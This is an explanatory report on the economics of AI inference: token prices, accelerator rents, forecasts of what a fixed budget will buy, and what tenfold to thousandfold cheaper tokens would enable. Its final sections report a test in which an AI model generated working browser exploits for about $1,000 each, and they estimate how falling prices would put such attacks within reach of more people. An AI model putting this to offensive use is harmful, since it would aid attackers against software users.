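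A discount on one model can draw customers from rival models without increasing total demand. When OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Luna in the summer, the model's daily token use rose 13.8-fold, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of OpenAI's gain in market share came from other developers.

Budgets take longer to change than prices. Dubach gives the example of a bank with $2 million approved for AI contract review. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its manager would struggle to justify a larger budget for a cheaper product. Dubach also cites a study by Mert Demirer and colleagues that found short-run elasticities just above 1. Demand could respond more strongly over several years, because developers may design agents that would have been too expensive at the old prices.

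### How rents can rise while token prices fall

How much a cut in token prices raises demand for accelerators depends on why prices fell. If the price of tokens halves and the elasticity of demand is 1.2, use grows 2.3-fold. Providers then need only 15% more accelerator time if the price fell because each accelerator now produces twice as many tokens, but 2.3 times as much if it fell because they cut their markups. Customers spend 15% more in both cases. A price war can therefore push up accelerator rents even when spending on tokens grows little.

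The identity for the cost of a task implies that if accelerator rents rise 48% in a year, token prices fall 43% and markups stay constant, tokens per accelerator-hour must rise about 2.6-fold. If token prices instead fall 58%, as Tunguz's other figures imply, tokens per accelerator-hour must rise 3.5-fold. Software gains of about threefold a year could explain most or all of this increase without subsidies.

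Software progress can't explain November's fall in token prices in the same way. Token prices fell 39% while the rent on a B200 rose 10.9%, so output per accelerator-hour must have risen 1.8-fold in a month, or markups must have shrunk. Threefold yearly software progress would raise output by only about 10% a month, so most of the fall must have come from customers moving to smaller models or from thinner markups.

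Phillips argues from the gap between accelerator rents and token prices that the AI industry's costs increasingly exceed what it can charge. Those two prices alone don't show this, because each accelerator now produces more tokens than before. Providers can still charge less than their full costs for a while by accepting losses. Long leases also delay the effect of higher rents. If a provider renews a quarter of its leases in a year at 40% more, its average rent rises by only 10%.

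Phillips also attributes lower token prices to cheap open-weight models and to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models probably matter to large companies mainly as a threat that pushes OpenAI and Anthropic to cut prices. Only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-weight or Chinese models.

### The case for lasting scarcity

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, set out the argument for scarcity in August in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He estimated that computing costs a developer $10 million to $15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If these are yearly figures, a developer with that margin can outbid almost any other customer. OpenAI and Anthropic already take about a third of new computing capacity.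 Dylan Patel expects their share to grow and expects them to use more of it for research, which would leave less for paying customers.

A Blackwell chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a megawatt runs about 500 of them. Dylan Patel's cost figures therefore work out to $2.30 to $3.40 per chip-hour, and the $50 million in revenue to $11.40. These figures suggest that rents could rise to several times cost before the best-earning developer lost money on accelerator time. But if the implied B200 price of $9.52 reflects what large customers pay, most of that increase has already happened.

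The $50 million figure is a high point for one company, and competition can reduce it. If Anthropic's average token price falls 22% and its output of tokens per megawatt doesn't rise, the figure drops to $39 million. The interview was also too optimistic about profits. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI might become profitable in the third quarter, but it made a heavy loss.

### The case for a glut

The argument for a glut is that the heaviest users are slowing their spending while more capacity is on the way. Ramp's top 1% of customers, who spend about $7,200 per employee per month on AI, cut that amount by nearly 10% in August. Kharazian told Phillips in November that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Five large technology companies invested $560 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Dubach, and much of the capacity they ordered has yet to arrive.

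Investors have become less confident. EconoTimes reported that NVIDIA's shares fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November, although the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also worried investors. Roytburg reports that Morgan Stanley warned that up to $300 billion of bonds financing neoclouds could be at risk if token prices fall. Some neoclouds borrowed to build data centres before they had tenants.

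If those tenants don't come, rents could fall a long way. Accelerator owners, like owners of memory factories, would keep operating even at very low prices, since electricity for an H100 costs less than 10 cents an hour. If an owner went bankrupt, the chips would stay in use, because a new owner could buy them cheaply and undercut everyone else. But bankruptcies would make it harder to borrow for new data centres, so supply would grow more slowly a year or two later.

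### What each case predicts for rents

For rents, money matters more than tokens:

**growth in rent = growth in spending on accelerator time ÷ growth in computing capacity**

Over the past year, capacity grew 2.6-fold and neocloud rents rose 48%. If the whole market paid those rents, spending on accelerator time grew about 3.8-fold. The table shows how the rent on an H100 would change over the next year if capacity grows 2.5-fold.

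| Growth in spending on accelerator time | Change in rent | H100 rent, from $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8-fold | Up 52% | $4.16 |
| 2.5-fold | None | $2.74 |
| Twofold | Down 20% | $2.19 |
| None | Down 60% | $1.10 |

The scarcity case corresponds to the top row and the glut case to the bottom two. If token spending rose 8% every month, as it did in November, it would grow 2.5-fold in a year. That would keep rents level if spending on accelerators grew at the same rate. If OpenRouter's flat spending continued for a year, it would lead to the bottom row.

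But OpenRouter's data exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from developers, which have grown much faster. Tunguz reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It then took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Developers also use investors' money to rent accelerators for research, which keeps rental prices up even when customers spend less.

So far the rental market gives little support to the glut case. Rents rose in November while AI shares were falling, and the one-week drop in B300 rents is too small to indicate a change of direction. Rents therefore seem more likely to rise than fall in early 2027. The end of the year is much less certain, because more of the capacity now on order will have arrived by then. Lease renewals should be the most reliable sign of a change, because large customers agree to them for long periods. If CoreWeave's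 customers begin renewing at lower rents instead of paying 30% to 50% more, supply has probably caught up with demand.

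## How to calculate what a fixed budget will buy in later years

The price of accelerator time is one of four things that decide how far a fixed budget will go. The others are software efficiency, providers' margins and the number of tokens in each task. A forecaster can combine their yearly rates of change:

**yearly growth in tasks per dollar = software gain × hardware gain × change in margins ÷ growth in tokens per task**

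A software gain of 3 means the same computing produces three times as much useful output as a year earlier. The hardware gain is the change in how much computing a dollar buys, so it falls below 1 when computing gets more expensive. A 50% price rise gives a gain of 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The change in margins is the old markup divided by the new one, so a cut in the markup from 2 to 1.5 gives 1.33.

The last term, token growth, is easy to count twice. Gundlach and colleagues derived their threefold software gain from the price of answering whole benchmark questions, so it already includes any change in the number of tokens a given question takes. A forecaster who uses that gain should enter token growth only if the buyer's own jobs get longer or the buyer chooses settings that make the model reason for longer.

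### Four cases for a $1,000 budget

Suppose $1,000 buys 1,000 tasks today. The table projects this budget's buying power over three years. It holds margins constant in every case and tokens per task constant in all but the last.

| Case | Yearly growth | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software gains 3, hardware gains 1.49 | 4.5-fold | 4,500 | 20,000 | 89,000 |
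| Software gains 3, computing 50% dearer each year | 2-fold | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Software gains 1.5, computing 50% dearer each year | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Software gains 3, hardware flat, tokens per task triple each year | None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second case, an hour on an accelerator that rents for $2.74 today would cost $9.25 after three years and do no more work. Neocloud rents rose 48% over the past year, but newer chips also did about 49% more work per dollar of purchase price. If both trends continue, they would roughly cancel out, and software improvements alone would triple the number of tasks a fixed budget buys each year.

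A shortage may also be brief. If the price of computing rises 50% in the first year and the rates of change from the first case then resume, the budget buys 2,000 tasks after one year, 8,900 after two and 40,000 after three. That is less than half of the 89,000 tasks in the first case, but it puts the buyer only about six months behind.

The last two cases both give 1,000 tasks, but for different reasons. In the third, the buyer gets exactly what $1,000 buys today. In the fourth, each task uses 27 times as many tokens after three years, which makes sense only if the model is doing a much bigger job. For example, a company that used to have a model check single contracts might now give it the more valuable task of comparing each one with every earlier agreement with the same supplier.

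### When the fall ends

Prices stop falling when dearer computing and longer tasks together cancel the software gain and any cut in margins:

**software gain × change in margins = rise in the price of computing × growth in tokens per task**

With constant margins, the table shows the yearly change in the price of computing that would just keep the price of a task level.

| Growth in tokens per task | Software gains 3 | Software gains 1.5 |
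|---|---|---|
| None | Price triples | Price rises 50% |
| 1.5-fold | Price doubles | No change |
| 2-fold | Price rises 50% | Price falls 25% |
| 3-fold | No change | Price falls 50% |

If software progress cuts the computing needed for a given task threefold each year, a buyer whose tasks stay the same will pay less per task each year unless the price of computing triples annually. For a buyer whose tasks double in length each year, a much smaller price increase would end the fall. A repeat of the 2026 rise in rents would be enough, unless better chips offset it.

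The rise has this effect only if it recurs every year. A single rise of 50% offsets log(1.5) ÷ log(3) = 0.37 years of threefold annual software progress, or about four and a half months, and prices then fall as fast as before.

### Scarce computing can slow research too

The second case assumes that software keeps improving threefold a year while computing gets more expensive. That may be too optimistic, because developers need computing to find the improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists three uses of computing that could each limit research: running experiments, running the AI agents that help with research, and training the models.

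A simple way to allow for this is to assume a fixed elasticity between research speed and research computing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives one half as an example, which means that four times as much computing doubles the speed. If computing becomes 50% more expensive and a developer's research budget stays the same, the developer can afford a third less computing. Research then slows by 18%, and a threefold yearly software gain becomes about 2.5-fold. If the price rises 50% each year for three years, the $1,000 buys about 2,700 tasks at the end instead of 8,000.

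Research budgets are growing, however. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a developer triples its spending while the price of computing rises by 50%, it still gets twice as much computing as the year before.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that even this may not be enough. In their model, good ideas become harder to find, so research computing has to keep growing just to keep software improving at a steady rate:

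**log(yearly software gain) = constant × log(yearly growth in research computing)**

If a developer triples its spending in a year while chips improve by 49%, its research computing grows 4.5-fold. If computing instead becomes 50% more expensive, its research computing only doubles. The logarithm of 2 is 46% of the logarithm of 4.5, so if software progress scales with the logarithm of growth in research computing, a threefold software gain falls to 3^0.46, or about 1.7-fold. Because computing also costs 1.5 times as much, a fixed budget then buys only 1.7/1.5, or about 1.1, times as much as the year before, and the fall in prices has nearly ended.

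Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They calculated that an AI model able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. They assumed that computing is the only thing limiting research. They used two families of open-weight AI models to test another part of their model, the link between training computation and the length of task an AI model can complete. That test can't show whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for fewer experiments.

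*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated how easily developers can replace computing with research labour. In its baseline model, labour was a good substitute, but in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour could barely replace computing at all. The data on research computing and wages were too limited to show which version is right.

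A software gain of 1.7 to 3 times a year is therefore plausible during a long shortage. If the price of computing rises 50% a year, a dollar will then buy 1.1 to 2 times as many tasks each year as it did the year before.

### A rate that slows with age

Each of the four cases uses a constant annual rate, but the price of a performance level falls fastest when the level is new. The table applies Roodman and Bye's measured rates to the same $1,000. If the logarithmic rate again declines linearly, the price falls about 350-fold over the first two years.

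| Task and assumption | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First became possible today, 4.7-fold a year from the third year | 37,000 | 350,000 | 1.7 million |
| Possible for two years, steady 4.7-fold a year | 4,700 | 22,000 | 104,000 |
| Possible for two years, logarithmic rate halves every two years | 3,700 | 9,300 | 18,000 |

If the logarithmic rate of decline keeps halving every two years, as in the last row, the price will never fall below about 1/87 of today's level. It would approach that floor even without a shortage or physical limit.

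The straight line is reliable only for the two years between the measurements. If extended further, it would reach zero a little over three years after a level first appeared, but prices for levels that old have kept falling.

These rates already include changes in software, hardware and margins, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply them by the gains in the four cases. They are more useful for checking those cases. The 4.5-fold growth in the first case suits established tasks but is too cautious for a task that has only just become possible. To account for an unexpected shortage, the forecaster can divide the age-based forecast by the factor by which the shortage raises computing prices. A single 50% rise, for example, means dividing by 1.5, which would cut the 350,000 tasks to about 235,000.

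### From a single number to a range

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows how to work with rates this uncertain. To examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers, Tadepalli gave each of six inputs a distribution instead of a single value and drew from all of them 200,000 times. Progress could keep accelerating in 49% of the draws. Learning the true rate of software efficiency gains would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

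Tadepalli's distribution for that rate pools four estimates, including the one by Gundlach and colleagues for GPQA Diamond. Its middle value is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold, and it ranges from 1.5- to 7.5-fold. Other estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the training computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That would make models of a given ability 4 to 8 times cheaper to run each year, by the square-root rule for converting training gains into running costs.

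The forecaster can give each of the three uncertain terms a low, a middle and a high value, with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%, and work out all 27 combinations in a spreadsheet. This is enough for a budget forecast, which doesn't need 200,000 draws. The values below are for a buyer whose tasks are getting longer.

| Term | Unfavourable (25%) | Middle (50%) | Favourable (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gain | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
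| Hardware gain | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Growth in tokens per task | 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold | None |

If margins stay constant and each combination of rates holds for three years, the $1,000 budget has the following prospects.

| Yearly growth in tasks per dollar | Chance | Tasks after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 11% | 700 or fewer |
| 1.3-fold | 23% | 2,400 |
| 2-fold | 31% | 8,000 |
| 3-fold | 23% | 27,000 |
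| 4.5-fold or more | 11% | 91,000 or more |

The forecaster can then say that the budget will probably buy between 2,400 and 27,000 tasks, with about a one-in-nine chance that it buys fewer than today. If the buyer's tasks stay the same length, the forecaster can leave out the token term. The middle result then rises to 27,000 tasks, and the worst combination gives 2,400.

This calculation treats the three terms as independent, but a shortage that makes computing more expensive may also slow software research. If the software and hardware gains always turned out well or badly together, the chance of buying fewer tasks than today would rise from 11% to 19%. The percentages are also only as reliable as the input values. Tadepalli similarly warns that the 49% is a share of draws, not the probability of the event.

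### A test on an older forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplied similar rates to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Her report is known as "biological anchors" because it estimated the computation needed by comparison with the human brain, a human lifetime, the genome and all of evolution. The estimates ran from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations.

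*Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the cost assumptions in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost about $10 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years, and better software to halve the computation needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it neared a limit of 1% of GDP. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2052.

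In 2026 Alexander compared these assumptions with later data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a report card by John Crox that used Epoch AI's measurements. Effective computing, which is physical computing multiplied by software efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The table's forecast for physical computing is the expected growth in effective computing divided by the expected software gain.

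| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Software efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computing | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Software accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. At 3.6-fold a year, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the rough scale Alexander mentions, would take 22 years. At 10.7-fold, it would take 12. Correcting only the software rate cuts the 22 years to 13, which removes most of the error.

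Cotra's software rate came mainly from a study of image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined task more directly. Even the unadjusted 1.7-fold rate would have shortened the 22 years only to about 18. Later research found that software progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy. A forecaster who applies the 4.7-fold rate for a two-year-old benchmark score to a new ability makes the same mistake of using progress on an easy task to predict progress on a harder one.

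Cotra had said that software was the component she had studied least. In his 2022 essay, Alexander also tested how sensitive the forecast was to its inputs, but he made software progress faster while making hardware progress and spending growth slower. These changes partly cancelled out, and the middle date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Changing one input at a time would have shown more clearly how much the forecast depended on software.

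Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Cotra's model. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, expected faster software progress than Cotra did, but much slower growth in spending and a slower fall in the price of computing. Their inputs moved the median date for transformative AI to about 2090. By 2023, the amount of computing a dollar could buy was already outside their 90% range. A budget forecaster should expect to set too narrow a range as well, even when using expert forecasts.

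A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure may have determined the late date in advance, and that Cotra might have offset a higher software rate by adjusting another input until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice of rate because almost no other studies existed. We can't settle this from the forecast alone, but a forecaster can guard against such adjustments by writing down every rate and its source before calculating the result.

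### Common mistakes

Epoch AI's thirteenfold yearly fall already includes better chips, so multiplying it by the hardware gain of 1.49 would count them twice and overstate the number of tasks 3.3-fold after three years. The same error is less obvious with numerical precision. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) finds that the price of a given computing speed falls about 30% a year at 16-bit precision, but 41% a year if buyers use the lower-precision formats that new chips offer. A 41% fall means a fixed budget buys 1.7 times as much computing speed each year, but the threefold software gain already includes the saving from lower precision. Combining the 1.7 and threefold gains gives 130,000 tasks after three years instead of 89,000.

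A budget forecast can go wrong by confusing the price of using the best model with the price of reaching a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues found that the first can rise while the second falls. If a company always buys the best model and its price per task triples from $1 to $3 over the next year, $1,000 will then buy about 330 tasks, regardless of the price of a fixed score.

Average prices cause similar confusion. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, the quality-adjusted price falls 71% a year, while the average price paid per token falls only 17%. If tokens per task stay constant, a budget that buys 1,000 tasks now would buy about 3,400 after a year at the first rate and 1,200 at the second. The first rate applies to a buyer who keeps the same quality and moves to cheaper models. The second also reflects changes in which models customers choose, so it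 describes the market's spending better than it describes any one buyer's options.

OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna was a one-time change that let a dollar buy five times as many tokens. A forecaster who assumes another fivefold gain in each of the next two years will expect a dollar to buy 125 times as many tokens as before the cut, which is 25 times what the discount alone provides. Introductory prices can also go back up. The safe approach is to include the discount in today's price and forecast later years from software and hardware improvements alone.

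### What to watch

A forecaster should decide in advance which readings would change the forecast. The thresholds below are based on judgement and apply to an original forecast that used a software gain of 3 and a hardware gain of 1.49.

| Series | Recent reading | Reading that calls for a change | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest price of a fixed score, using models still on sale | Falls 47% a quarter on average, 32% for scores two years old | Falls less than 20% a quarter for three quarters on most benchmarks | Lower total growth to 2.4-fold a year or less |
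| Open-weight price of a fixed score | Falls 4.6- to 4.7-fold a year | Falls about 2.2-fold while rents are steady | Lower the software gain to 1.5 |
| Rents when large customers renew leases | Up 30% to 50% at CoreWeave | Up another 50% with no gain in speed | Lower the hardware gain to 0.67 |
| Developers' spending on computing | Grows 3- to 4-fold a year | Grows less than 2-fold | Lower the software gain towards 2 |
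| Tokens per task in the buyer's own records | Differs by buyer | Triples in a year | Divide growth by 3 |

Chip shipments give earlier warning because they show how much computing will soon reach the market. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the quarter before. The total computing power shipped doubled, because the newer chips are also faster. Several more quarters like that, with enough electricity to run the chips, would be reason to expect lower rents in late 2027. Contract prices for memory also move before accelerator prices, but they should change the forecast less, because a doubling of the HBM price would raise the price of accelerator time by only 6% to 25%.

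A single reading is seldom enough to justify changing the forecast. For the same 18 months of prices, Zhu estimates a quality-adjusted fall of 29% to 59% a year, depending on the benchmarks and the treatment of measurement error. Waiting for a second reading, or for another series to move the same way, delays a revision by at most three months. If compute rents rise while prices for open-weight models keep falling at the usual rate, for example, software or better chips are still offsetting the higher rents, and the forecast can stay as it is.

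## What becomes possible at prices ten, a hundred or a thousand times lower

A budget forecast gives the number of tasks a fixed sum will buy, but it doesn't show which new jobs become worth doing. Judging a scenario built on much lower prices requires knowing whether the job needs more attempts, more copies or a better model, because lower prices directly increase only the first two. A hard puzzle with a checkable answer may only need more attempts. Reading a large archive needs more copies of the same model, each running on different material. A job that current models can't do, however long they run, needs a better model.

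Prices for established tasks fall an estimated 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, they fall tenfold in a year and a half, a hundredfold in three years and a thousandfold in about four and a half years.

### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

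Suppose an attempt at a hard problem costs $1 and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving it. The table shows what happens as the price falls while the model stays the same.

| Price per attempt | Attempts for $1,000 | Chance of success | Cost of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1,000 | 1% | $69,000 |
| 10 cents | 10,000 | 9.5% | $6,900 |
| 1 cent | 100,000 | 63% | $690 |
| 0.1 cents | 1 million | Over 99.9% | $69 |

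At today's price, the job looks hopeless on a budget of $1,000, but that will probably be enough after a hundredfold fall. A better model could have the same effect. If its chance of success per attempt were 100 times higher, spending $1,000 at today's price would give a 63% chance of success.

Real problems are less uniform. Suppose the model cannot solve half of them, and each attempt at the others has a 1 in 50,000 chance of success. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000, and after a tenfold fall in price, $1,000 still gives about a 9% chance of solving a problem. But after a hundredfold fall the chance is only 43%, and it cannot exceed 50% at any price.

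The formula also counts a success if any attempt is right, but the buyer still has to find the right one. Software can cheaply verify a formal mathematical proof or run a program's tests, but nothing comparable exists for a legal strategy. Choosing the most common answer, as OpenAI's system did with o3's 1,024 attempts at a visual puzzle, doesn't help when only one attempt in 100,000 is right.

Even a strict checker can fail when successes are rare. If it accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones, then:

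**chance that an accepted answer is right = p ÷ (p + f × (1 − p))**

If one attempt in 100,000 is right on average, a checker that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 will accept about 100 wrong answers for every right one, so only about 1% of accepted answers will be right. Cheaper attempts don't change this share, because right and wrong answers increase in proportion. At $1 per answer, an employee could review the 101 answers accepted from 100,000 attempts for about $100. Without the automatic checker, the employee would have to review all 100,000 answers for $100,000, and the cost of the attempts would hardly matter.

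### What larger budgets have bought so far

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, May 2025) described how reasoning models become more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them. Tests in 2026 showed how much the improvement depends on the task.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 leading models on seven benchmarks. The study raised the token budgets, replaced old parts of long histories with summaries and let the models submit up to 999 answers per run. The table covers the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and shows the average gain from exceeding the usual budget. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

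| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10-fold | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78-fold | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4-fold | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9-fold | 0.3 |
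| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625-fold | 0.3 |

The usual budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large and the researchers less than doubled them, so the small gains there don't show that more spending is useless. HealthBench is much clearer evidence of that, because using 625 times as many tokens produced almost no improvement. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because it was measured on only 12 problems, with a margin of error of 11 points either way.

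Repeated submissions helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam when the model had a reliable checker. They added 25.2 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. The 9.3 overstates what a user without an answer key would gain, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, while the user would have to pick one. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then abandoned it.

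*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly finds the largest gains where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity. Models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

The institute also compared the tokens an agent needs for a job with the time a skilled person would take. It fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a job ten times longer needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Its rounded examples rise more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's. If the power law holds, a tenfold fall in price lets the same budget cover jobs at least ten times longer, provided the model can do them.

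Older models often stop improving however much a user spends. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models tested levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. Epoch AI also notes that people can do many tasks that current AI can't do with any amount of inference. If spending ten times as much on a job today doesn't help, a tenfold fall in price probably won't either, so a forecaster should test the job at several budgets before assuming that lower prices will make it possible.

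### More copies of the same model

Cheap models are already capable enough for some jobs. CatalystNeuro had a model read about 10,000 papers to find out how often scientists reuse datasets from a public archive. In August 2026 this cost a little over $100, or about 1 cent per paper. At March prices, using a model of the same quality would have cost several thousand dollars, which would have limited the study to a sample.

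A buyer can also run out of useful material. The company with supply contracts can buy 20,000 checks for $1,000 today and could buy 20 million after a thousandfold fall in price, far more than it has contracts. It might then compare every contract with every other. If one comparison costs as much as one check, $1,000 covers all the pairs among 200 contracts today and would cover all the pairs among about 6,300 after the fall. The number of contracts grows only about 32-fold because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of contracts.

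Epoch AI's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world could run at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. It starts with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because memory limits accelerator production. It converts these shipments into an equivalent number of NVIDIA GB300 chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

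| Model | Agents at once | Equivalent full-time workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models | 30 to 170 million | 140 to 720 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 8 billion |

The ranges for leading models come from Stewart's summary of the research. The number of workers is about four times the number of agents because an agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. The comparison covers only hours, not speed or quality.

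These figures are upper bounds. They assume that data centres open on time, that every chip is working, and that none is training models or running experiments. If only 20% of the computing served paying customers, the leading models could supply 6 to 34 million agents, which would work as many hours as about 28 to 144 million people. The top of that range still exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

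It is much less certain that anyone would pay for so many agents. Li and Bye calculate that this 20% would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless prices fell, customers would then be buying only about a fifth to two-fifths of what that computing could supply. Nearly two billion cheap agents might be useful for reading papers, but they could not do work that needs a better model.

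### The limit set by people

Suppose a job takes $100 of model use and $50 of human review. The table shows its total cost as model prices fall.

| Fall in model prices | Model use | Human review | Total | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $50 | $150 | |
| 10-fold | $10 | $50 | $60 | 2.5 |
| 100-fold | $1 | $50 | $51 | 2.9 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 cents | $50 | $50.10 | 3.0 |

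The job never becomes more than three times cheaper, even if the model is free:

**largest possible saving = (model use + human review) ÷ human review**

The first tenfold fall in prices takes $90 off the total, while a further hundredfold fall takes off less than $10.

Even if token prices fell a hundredfold, the time people have to review AI's work could still limit output. OpenAI describes a project in which three engineers directed AI agents that wrote about a million lines of code in five months. The team merged roughly 1,500 changes, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. The changes averaged about 670 lines each, so to read their full share, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,300 lines a day.

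Cheap models can replace part of the human review. After a hundredfold fall in prices, $5 buys extra checking that would cost $500 today. If that checking cut human review from $50 to $10, the job would cost $16, about a ninth of the original $150. How much review models can replace depends on how well they can find their own mistakes and on whether someone has to accept legal responsibility for the result.

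### What known jobs would cost

In 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software developers, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of more than 800,000 lines that GitHub couldn't have afforded before AI agents. Toub led the work and said it took about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

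The next table applies the same falls in price to three jobs. The browser attacks come from a test by Epoch AI.

| Job | Model use today | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 papers | $100 | $10 | $1 | 10 cents |
| One working browser attack | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| GitHub's rewrite | $120,000 | $12,000 | $1,200 | $120 |

A small software company could afford the rewrite at $12,000, but the table leaves out labor costs. If an engineer costs $5,000 a week, Toub's three weeks add $15,000, and a hundredfold fall in token prices makes the project only about eight times cheaper. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that Toub's colleagues also reviewed the work and wrote some of the connecting software. If their time cost another $50,000, the same fall in token prices would make the project less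 than three times cheaper. The project took 14.5 weeks, and even then no human read all 800,000 lines.

The saving compared with human labour is harder to estimate. Discussing a different project, The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that the $6 million OpenAI quoted as the cost without AI seems inflated, and that no sensible company would have attempted the project by hand. If a project would not have gone ahead without AI, using AI saves no labour costs, so a buyer can better judge it by the value of the finished work.

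Rewrites also suit agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do. When the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, moved it to another programming language, they could check the new version with their existing tests, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Engineer's Codex warns, however, that agents miss behaviour of the old system that nobody wrote down. A new product has no old version to match, so people have to decide what it should do. The price of GitHub's rewrite is therefore a poor guide to the price of 800,000 lines of new software.

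*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that in a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six recent versions of Firefox that the researchers tried. The attacks were made in an offline environment and took about $1,000 of computing each. That figure excludes preparation and earlier experiments, which brought the total for Firefox to more than $100,000. The researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome without success, so $1,000 is not a general price for breaking into a browser.

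### Dangerous abilities on small budgets

An attacker can usually tell whether an attack worked, so repeated attempts are useful in hacking. An attack that costs $100,000 in model use today would cost about $5,000 in two years if prices fall 4.5-fold a year. At the average thirteenfold yearly fall, it would cost about $600, which many more people could afford.

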